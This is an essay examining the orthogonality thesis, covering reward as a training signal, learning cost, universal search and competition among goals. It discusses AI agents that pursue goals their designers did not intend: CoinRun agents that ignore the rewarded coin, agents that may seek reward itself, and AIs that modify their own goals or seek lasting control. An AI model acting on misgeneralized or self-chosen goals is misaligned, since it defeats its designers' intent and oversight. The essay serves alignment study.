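When a person takes up chess, the same brain learns the game and plays it. AI developers can separate learning from playing. For example, DeepMind could finish training AlphaZero, save its weights and use them unchanged for years. The orthogonality thesis pairs an agent's intelligence with its final goal, so it matters what counts as the agent, and there are at least three candidates.

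| Possible agent | In AlphaZero's case | Goals it can pursue well |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen network, whose weights no longer change | The finished chess player | Winning ordinary chess |
| A continuing learner with a fixed objective | Self-play training that never stops | Winning chess, even if the pieces start to move differently |
| A learning algorithm together with its designers | The training method and DeepMind's researchers | Any win condition they can program for a suitable board game |

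If an engineer redefined winning as losing every piece, the frozen player's old policy and value estimates would still lead it to play ordinary chess unless the end of the game was a few moves away. Some frozen networks are more flexible. The XLand agent, for example, takes its goal as an input, but it does well only on the kinds of goal it practised.

The system that keeps learning could adapt if the rules of chess changed to let pawns move sideways, because new games would teach it new heuristics. But it would still be learning to win, since nothing in its learning process can change how games are scored.

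Only the algorithm together with its designers can switch to a new goal and become good at it, but this combination is an odd sort of agent. Tomašev and colleagues made stalemate count as a win in order to study game design, so for them the new objective was a means. If anything had stalemate as a final goal, it was the player they trained. The algorithm and its designers are better described as a way of making agents, which is enough to support the claim that a capable agent could exist for more or less any goal.

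### Learning ability and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning ability with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he performs well. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems, and people would still consider her intelligent. In AI, learning and competence are normally separate, and a trained agent can use its skills without receiving any more reward.

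The frozen AlphaZero is superb at chess but cannot learn, while the algorithm that trained it has a great deal of learning ability. Someone who uses the player to prove intelligence and the algorithm to prove flexibility is describing two different things. That would be a mistake in an argument about what one agent can do, but not in an argument about which agents could exist.

Drexler distinguishes the developers, the reinforcement-learning system and the agent it trains, each with its own purpose. He would not call the algorithm and its designers together an agent. The learning system runs agents, records what happens and produces better ones. Rewards guide this process, but the learning system doesn't receive them. He describes general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, and thinks many separate programs could provide it together, much as an industry does.

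Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that if great intelligence can serve nearly any goal, it can serve a small one, such as translating a single sentence. A system with that goal would gain nothing by acquiring resources or protecting itself for years.

In *Two subsystems*, part of a series on brain-like AI last revised in 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts the learner and the source of its objective inside one system. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up over 90% of the brain. On his account, its output is useless at first and becomes useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts encoded in the genome and sends reward to the learner. In his simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying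 nuts and a human's brainstem rewards high social status, so similar learners acquire very different skills.

A machine with this design would keep learning. Its programmers could choose a reward that no animal has, such as one for increasing a bank balance. Byrnes thinks general intelligence doesn't require human social instincts, because some sociopaths lack many of them and still reason and plan very well.

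He does expect some limits on the reward early in training. A learner that knows nothing probably needs a reward for curiosity, and perhaps another for paying attention to people or language. Once it knew more, it could look for information to help it reach its goal, and the programmers could probably remove the curiosity reward. So a machine might need other rewards before it could pursue a single unusual goal competently.

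### One final goal and many subgoals

A designer usually chooses an agent's final goal once, before the agent starts work, but the agent meets new subgoals for as long as it operates. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might have to learn to prospect for iron, design a factory, negotiate with a landowner and repair a furnace.

Suppose the agent meets a thousand such subgoals that each take as much training as MuZero used for one Atari game. Training for the designer's chosen goal happens once and takes 480 TPU-hours, while training for the subgoals takes 480,000 TPU-hours, or 500 days if the agent learns them one after another on the same hardware. Real subgoals would overlap and vary enormously in difficulty, but even a modest amount of re-learning adds up if an agent has to do it for as long as it operates.

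AlphaZero's designers could use its algorithm to train one player to win at chess and another to lose, but this deals only with the choice of a final goal. An agent that discovers halfway through building a factory that it has to negotiate can't rely on a researcher to write a reward for negotiation and start a training run.

A frozen network would have to rely on what it had already learned and whatever it could still learn through its memory, as AdA does. A system that kept training could also change its weights, but its fixed objective might give it very little guidance. If it received reward only for finished paperclips, a good first meeting with the landowner would bring no reward for months. The agent would need its own way to judge whether the meeting had gone well.

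The agent could also take over the designers' job by writing a reward for the subgoal, building a simulator, training a new network and using that network as a tool, while its own final goal stayed the same. SIMA 2's training already automates part of this. Like a human designer, the agent could choose the reward, but it would also need to know what the trained network would actually pursue.

### Is the reward the goal?

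Going from "any reward function can be plugged in" to "any final goal can result" assumes that a system trained on a reward will adopt whatever the reward measures as its goal. Byrnes doesn't assume this, even for people. The brainstem has no concept of debt, so it can't directly reward someone for getting out of debt. That goal has to develop from simpler drives together with what the person has learned. Slides from 2026 by de Font Reaulx describe a related puzzle in theories of natural agents. Reward is supposed to be simple enough to be an innate teaching signal, yet also to be what the agent fundamentally values.

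Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward mainly changes how an agent thinks and doesn't automatically become what it wants. He imagines someone who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The AI may later learn that the button causes these changes. But its training has never rewarded thoughts about the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to seize the button instead of tidying up.

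Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with the reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the room, an agent that looks for red things gets as much reward as one that looks for that object. He also thinks we can learn little about real agents from proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, because they depend on far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

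These arguments are about what training is likely to produce. They don't show that an agent could never value its reward, and Turner accepts that some people value theirs. In 2023 he added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without using a model to plan.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested what happens when two possible goals always coincide in training. They used CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin ends the level and gives the only reward, 10 points in this experiment.

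The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

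Changing the reward function might have made no difference to the trained agent. Suppose the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the spot at the end of the level instead of for touching the coin. Because the coin was always on that spot, every training episode would have given the same reward at the same moment. With the same random numbers, training with either reward function would have produced exactly the same network, and so the same behaviour.

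This agent may not have had a single goal. Its value function gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. It reached the wall 114 times and each time went through and continued to the right, although its value function was highest just before the wall. The policy seemed to favor moving right and the value function seemed to favor reaching the wall, while the designers had rewarded getting the coin.

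In another game, a subgoal seemed to become a goal in its own right. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys earned no reward and collecting them delayed the reward for that chest.

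"Goal" here describes behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim that the networks contained an explicit aim. They proposed a test to distinguish a wrong goal from simple incompetence. It compares how well a path fits a goal-seeking agent and how well it fits a mechanical rule. They tried it on artificial paths across a grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability of an agent for paths that led reliably to the wrong place, and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation becomes impractical in larger worlds.

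### Can better training fix the goal?

In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. So the agent could learn to pursue the coin, but in the original levels it couldn't be distinguished from the end of the level.

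Agents needed more varied training in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Further learning after deployment might also help. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE pursued the coin correctly after it continued learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had moved. A system like this keeps learning, so a goal that looks wrong when its weights are frozen may not be the one it ends up with.

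All of these remedies are easier when designers know which two goals the agent might confuse. For example, they can move a coin during training to separate those goals. If the goal concerns the next thousand years, they can't run a training episode to the end, so they would have to reward early signs of success, and the agent might learn to pursue those signs instead.

Turner's claim is also disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, notes that the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. AlphaZero seems closer to optimizing reward than the CoinRun agent does, because its search uses the actual score whenever it reaches the end of a game. Even a policy-gradient method can produce an agent that seeks reward, through meta-learning. In RL², for example, the agent receives its reward as an input and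 adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it.

Whether an agent adopts its reward as a goal therefore depends on the algorithm, the training tasks and what the agent can observe. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes distinguishes two requirements. Outer alignment means that the reward reflects what the designers intend, and inner alignment means that the system values its plans according to the reward they would actually bring. The original CoinRun reward was correct, but the agent's inner alignment failed.

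These failures weaken one argument for orthogonality without giving much evidence against the thesis. An agent that jumps skilfully over obstacles on its way to the wrong place combines ability with a goal nobody chose. But the fact that a programmer can write any reward function doesn't prove that every final goal is possible.

### Would a learner absorb human goals?

Some critics argue that a machine reaching human-level ability by absorbing human culture would also absorb human goals, along with the human idea that some goals are stupid. They think the orthogonality thesis sounds right only until someone specifies how the intelligence works. Their premise is reasonable, since language models learn much of what they know from human writing.

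But learning about a goal doesn't require adopting it. A historian can understand why people went on crusades without wanting to join one, and Byrnes notes that sociopaths can correctly answer questions about ethics without being at all motivated by ethics. Human culture also contains a huge range of goals. Armstrong mentions religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and suggests that designers could use reinforcement to make motives like these even more extreme.

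Armstrong also points out that people work hard towards goals they don't share if an employer pays them or someone threatens them with a gun. A designer could build both roles into one machine. A simple program would check progress towards the chosen goal, and a capable learner would depend on that program for its reward or survival. The learner might have ordinary motives while the whole machine made paperclips. Here, too, what the agent wants depends on where one draws its boundary, though Armstrong expects a humanlike learner to adopt the imposed goal before long.

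Even if every learner raised on human culture ended up with human goals, that would rule out only one way of making a paperclip maximiser. Such an agent could still exist if any other method worked. According to Armstrong, anyone who denies this must believe that neither reinforcement learning nor evolution could produce the agent, and that a determined society would fail to design it even with a million years to try.

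The objection from culture is more serious for the claim that people could give any goal to the superintelligent machines they can build. Armstrong considers two ways this claim could be false. Such machines might all converge on a few goals, which he thinks is very unlikely, or some goals might be unreachable, which he finds more plausible. If human culture were the only practical source of very high ability, goals that few people could take seriously might be unreachable.

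## Would a high re-learning cost count against the orthogonality thesis?

Some goals might be out of reach because learning to pursue them would take too many resources. Whether that would damage the orthogonality thesis depends on the version of the thesis. The reply that generality lies in the learner has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent needs suitable heuristics to pursue a goal efficiently.
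2. A general learner can acquire those heuristics for any feasible goal, meaning any goal that some physically possible agent could pursue well.
3. The learning is affordable.
4. So a highly capable agent could have any feasible goal.

Critics and defenders can agree that agents need heuristics. The versions of the thesis differ in what else they require.

| Claim | Does it need a general learner? | Does learning have to be affordable? |
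|---|---|---|
| Existence form: a highly intelligent agent could have more or less any goal | No, a separate design for each goal would do | No, as long as it is physically possible |
| Strong form: wanting a goal adds no difficulty to achieving it | No | No, but wanting the goal must not make learning cost more than pursuing it for pay |
| Practical claim: people could give any goal to the machines they can build | No, but they need some method for each goal | Yes |
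| Orthogonality at runtime: one agent could switch between any goals | Yes | Yes, at every switch |

Suppose training a superb paperclip-maker would occupy every computer on Earth for a thousand years. Nobody would do it, but the agent would still be possible, and once trained it might be as efficient as any other. It would be less efficient if it had to keep learning subgoals that took a lot of computation while it worked, but so would agents with other final goals.

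The argument also takes for granted that a trained agent will adopt the goal its trainers reward, which the CoinRun agents did not do.

### Paid to make paperclips

The strong form already allows for goals that are hard to achieve, so needing a lot of re-learning doesn't alone count against it. In a version of Yudkowsky's thought experiment, two agents are identical except that one wants money and the other wants paperclips, and aliens pay the first agent for every paperclip. Neither knows anything about metal, and learning to find iron, draw wire and run a factory takes 5,000 TPU-hours. Both agents have to do this learning, so wanting paperclips for their own sake adds none, and that would still be true if it took five million TPU-hours. Re-learning would count against the strong form only if the agent that wants the goal for its own sake had to do it and the other agent didn't.

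*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* emphasises the need to keep translating "paperclip" into a changing picture of physics. That need doesn't meet this condition, because the paid agent has to do the same translation for as long as its pay depends on paperclips. However, the paid agent can give up paperclips if the work stops being worthwhile, and the other agent can't.

Understanding a goal may also take a lot of learning. A commenter on *The Obliqueness Thesis* asked Taylor why an agent's goals must be computationally tractable, since people often want things they can't achieve. She replied that she had in mind cases like animals that can't do mathematics and so can't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. But an agent that was hired to find beautiful proofs, and didn't value them itself, would also have to learn to recognise them.

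Goals that provide no usable training signal are a harder case. Suppose the aliens want a distant galaxy to be beautiful in a million years. An agent that has learned science and engineering in ordinary jobs could read their contract and start planning, but an agent rewarded from the start of training only for that galaxy's beauty would never receive any reward, so it would learn nothing.

That comparison is unfair, because only one agent had an education. If both had the same education, they would be equally good at planning for the galaxy, but the developers would still have to make one of them want the result. They can hire an agent by writing down what they want, but to change what a trained system wants, they generally need examples or rewards that distinguish the intended goal from similar ones. With current methods, it may therefore be harder to make an agent want a goal that nobody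 can measure than to hire one to work towards it. This is a problem for the practical claim, but not for Yudkowsky's strong form, which is about whether such an agent would be any less capable or more complicated.

### The overhead ratio

A general learner may need more resources than a system designed for one goal. For a goal g, the overhead ratio is

R(g) = general learner's cost of becoming competent at g / best specialist's cost

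Suppose the best specialists could learn goals A and B for 100 TPU-hours each and goal C for 10,000. The table shows what a general learner would need in three imaginary cases.

| Overhead ratio | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for every goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 for A and C, 500 for B | 200 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| One-tenth of the specialist's cost | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |

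If the ratio is constant, the general learner wastes computation but gives no goal an advantage. A tenfold fall in the price of computing would make up for the waste.

If the ratio differs between goals, the learner is biased. With a budget of 25,000 TPU-hours, it could learn A and C but not B, even though a specialist could learn B as easily as A. Meta-learning can produce this bias, as it did in the 11-armed bandit, where the network had learned a code that would mislead it in a different task. A biased learner makes the practical claim harder to defend but not the existence form, because a specialist could still learn B.

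If the ratio grows with difficulty, the general learner does reasonably well at easy goals but becomes hopeless at hard ones. Highly intelligent agents are supposed to do hard things, so nobody could then defend the thesis by pointing to general learners. But hard goals would require too many resources whatever they were about, so the result would be evidence against general learners rather than against particular goals.

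The true ratio is hard to measure because nobody knows how few resources the best possible specialist would need. DreamerV3 often matched or beat existing specialists, which suggests a low ratio for many games. MuZero learned nothing in Montezuma's Revenge while Ape-X made some progress, which suggests the ratio can vary a lot between objectives.

### Running every program at once

Universal search, a method the computer scientist Leonid Levin invented in the 1970s, is a general problem-solver that provably takes at most a constant factor longer than the best specialist. It works on problems whose answers a program can check quickly, such as finding the factors of a large number.

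As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Levin's method runs every possible program in parallel and checks whatever each one produces. A program that is l bits long gets a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. If some program of that length can solve the problem in time T, including the check, the search will finish within

2ˡ × T

Nobody has to know in advance which program works. The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so if the best program takes twice as long on a larger number, the limit on the search time only doubles.

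But the factor can be enormous. Suppose a 100-bit program, about as long as 12 letters of text, solves a problem in a millionth of a second. Levin's search could take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long, or about 40 million billion years. Most useful programs are much longer than 100 bits.

The factor is also constant only within one type of problem. It is about a million for a goal whose best program has 20 bits and about a trillion for one whose best program has 40 bits. Universal search therefore resembles the case in which the overhead ratio differs between goals, though it does show that the ratio is finite for every goal whose solutions can be checked quickly.

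Hutter's own algorithm brings the factor down to 5. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the problem at hand, and 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. The total time is at most

5t + d × (time to calculate t) + c

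where t is the time limit of any program that the proofs cover. The numbers d and c depend on the program but not on the size of the problem.

Here Hutter adds the enormous number, c, to the running time instead of multiplying by it. He estimates c as roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as a sentence, c is around 10³⁰⁹ steps. That delay would be negligible only for a problem that already took far more steps to solve. Hutter calls such bounds "tremendous" and warns that ignoring constants can be severely misleading.

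Both methods also leave out many of the goals that matter here. Hutter notes that reinforcement learning doesn't fit the form that Levin's search requires, and that his own theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. A related algorithm for agents in unknown environments takes time proportional to 2ˡ, where l is the maximum length of the programs it considers.

Similar results exist for learning from examples. In *A Universal Learning Algorithm*, Goldreich and Ron (1997) describe a method that can learn any class of concepts with resources proportional to those of the best learner for that class. They later corrected a stronger version of one theorem, which had wrongly claimed that the method could be optimal in both computing time and number of examples.

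### How experience reduces the constant

Experience could make universal search far more practical. Achille and Soatto (2025) develop this idea in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, following a suggestion from the 1980s by the pioneering machine learning theorist Ray Solomonoff. A solver that already knows useful procedures can describe a new program briefly by referring to them, just as a cook can write "make a white sauce" instead of listing every step.

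Suppose experience reduces the description of the 100-bit program to 20 bits. The factor falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2²⁰, and the search that could have taken 40 million billion years now takes about a second. Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this:

log(greatest possible speed-up) = information the training data share with the solution

In the example, that information is 80 bits, so the search becomes up to 2⁸⁰ times faster. Schmidhuber (2004) proposed a practical design of this kind, the *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, which searches for programs that can adapt and reuse earlier solutions.

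This strengthens the case for a general learner, but it also makes the learner less neutral between goals. Data about factories share more information with a plan for making paperclips than with a plan for composing music. Two goals that were equally hard to learn at first can differ greatly in difficulty after training, unless the training covers both. Achille and Soatto limit their theory to tasks where solutions can be checked or scored, and acknowledge that in most real problems an agent also has to learn about an uncertain world.

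It would help if the overhead grew more slowly with program length. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) asks whether methods like Levin's could replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one, such as the square of the program's length. For a 100-bit program, that would reduce the factor from 2¹⁰⁰ to 10,000.

### Raj's case against a universal learner

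Raj (2012) argues in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* that no efficient universal learner can exist. He considers an agent that gets no help from a teacher and has to explore a complex world for itself. His argument has three steps, which he presents as hypotheses:

- The smallest agent that can achieve a set of goals must get larger, without limit, as the set grows to include goals that need new information about the world.
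- To learn a set of goals efficiently, an agent must start with certain pieces of information specific to those goals, which Raj calls microconcepts. If it lacks them, it can find them only by blind variation and testing, as evolution does.
- Agents that can efficiently learn more goals of this kind must therefore start out larger.

He then estimates how long blind search would take. If an agent needs C bits of information, and has to get R bits right at once before it sees any improvement, the total effort is

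½ × 2ᴿ × κ × C² / R

where κ is the cost of testing an agent, per bit of its size. Raj uses 400 million bits for C, within the range of estimates for the useful information in the human genome. He sets R at 30 and assumes that testing a complete agent takes 25 years. This gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ years of testing, or 170 million years if a billion agents live at the same time.

The answer depends heavily on R, and Raj has no measurement of it. Raising R from 30 to 40 multiplies the effort by 768, and lowering it from 30 to 20 divides the effort by 683.

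The first step has some mathematical support. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that any program able to learn to predict all sequences up to a high level of complexity must itself be very complex, even with unlimited data and computation. It also proves that such a program exists for any chosen level of complexity and need not be much more complex than the sequences.

The claim about microconcepts is much weaker, because it assumes most of what Raj wants to prove. It assumes that agents can find missing microconcepts only by blind search, which would obviously make learning an unfamiliar goal slow. An agent might instead build them from concepts it already has, or find them in a library. Language models start with enormous amounts of human writing, and Raj's definition of unassisted learning excludes that kind of help.

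Raj's estimate is compatible with Levin's and Hutter's work because he counts the time, energy and other resources used in acting in the world, not steps of computation. Levin's search is all computation and needs an easy way to check answers. An agent with an accurate simulator could test a billion ideas without acting in the world, so Raj's estimate applies only when the agent has no such model. He recognises that the role of computing speed is an open issue.

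Even if all three steps were correct, they would not count against the existence form, because Raj assumes that for any set of goals, some agent is large enough to learn it efficiently. He denies only that one agent of fixed size could do this for every set.

### Which goals would win?

A goal can be possible and still be very rare. A reader of Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that people often use the thesis to make the more specific prediction that an AI with a silly goal will keep that goal as it becomes vastly more intelligent. The possibility of such an agent doesn't show that this will happen.

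The compute needed for re-learning could affect which goals are common. Suppose developers use the same total compute for each of two goals, and training one agent takes 1,000 TPU-hours for the first goal and 10,000 for the second. About 91% of the agents will have the first goal.

Millidge's trade-off also affects whether developers build general systems. Suppose each specialist takes 5,000 TPU-hours to design and 1,000 to train, while a general learner takes a million to develop. If the general learner's overhead ratio is 3, it needs 3,000 TPU-hours for each new goal, compared with 6,000 for a new specialist, and it uses less compute in total after 333 goals. If the ratio is 7, it needs 7,000 per goal and always uses more. Developers would then probably build many specialists, and few agents would be able to switch goals easily. Millidge is right that the steepness of the trade-off could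 shape the future of AI, even though it leaves all the goals possible.

Competition can magnify small differences. Suppose Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser has 95% of a rival's efficiency, so that its resources grow by 9.5% a round while the rival's grow by 10%. If they start equal, the rival has 1.6 times as much after 100 rounds and 95 times as much after 1,000. A difference too small to matter for the existence form could nearly eliminate a goal if competition lasted long enough.

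*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes another way that competition could make AIs' goals more alike. An AI might want to promise someone a reward for cooperating, but once the person had cooperated, it would have no reason to give the reward. If others could see its goals, it might do better by changing them so that it wanted to keep its promises. Miller and colleagues expect few such changes in an AI with no serious rivals. They think almost all the original goals would be replaced by ones suited to survival if there were many equally powerful AIs, all barely surviving.

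They conclude that the thesis is false if it means that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't dispute the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. Their mechanism doesn't involve heuristics, so goals could converge even if re-learning took no effort.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* more ambitiously predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence itself. The essay takes seriously the objection that an agent with a crude goal might need to win only once, if it could then prevent any rival from arising. It replies that keeping control forever would also take great intelligence. But an agent could develop that intelligence as a means and still want paperclips. A commenter also points out that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, so competition might favour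 huge numbers of simple agents.

Re-learning would make goals cluster only if it were harder for some final goals than for others. If most of the learning is about shared subgoals, such as mining and negotiation, the differences may be small. They would be larger for goals that provide little feedback, which developers already have a reason to avoid.

### Does intelligence need values?

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence and values can't be separated in practice. In animals they evolved together. A bitter taste feels unpleasant and also acts as a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Vision concentrates on dangers and opportunities instead of recording everything equally. Heylighen therefore regards values as filters that select what is relevant.

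Without such filters, an agent would face the frame problem, which is that it cannot examine everything that might matter. Heylighen thinks language models avoid this problem because they learn human values along with human knowledge, so they go straight to plausible and acceptable answers. If developers forced such a model to maximise only paperclips, he argues, it would lose its filters and face the frame problem again.

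Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs something to determine what is relevant, but it needn't be a human value. AlphaZero's policy and value function serve this purpose in chess, and it learned both from a rule about winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to notice iron ore and ignore the colour of the sky. Heylighen describes animals' heuristics for survival and reproduction, and his argument mostly supports the premise that efficient agents need heuristics.

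He also thinks that a single overriding goal is incompatible with flexible intelligence. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) answers a related argument by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, that a superintelligent AI able to reason about ethics would also reconsider its own goals. Häggström replies that an AI with one final goal would still have to think about many different subgoals, since the best ones depend on the circumstances. It would judge any change to its final goal by that goal, so a paperclip maximiser would usually conclude that keeping the goal would produce more paperclips. He allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI offering it a huge number of paperclips to switch.

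Heylighen argues against the paperclip maximiser partly because it could never list every possible obstacle, from termites to meteorites, and plan for each one. Factory managers can't do that either, but they still manage to produce paperclips, because an agent's plans can succeed without being provably the best.

His account of language models even gives the thesis some support. He says that they have no goals of their own and take on the goals of their users. Such a system can be capable and still serve many different goals. He also accepts that language models need safeguards against users with criminal goals, which would hardly be necessary if the models' knowledge came with values that reliably ruled out such goals.

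Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about which agents are likely to exist. Human writing is currently one of the cheapest sources of heuristics for almost any task, and a model trained on it will probably also pick up some human preferences. Developers who wanted an agent without those preferences might have to train them away or find another source of heuristics, and either could be expensive.
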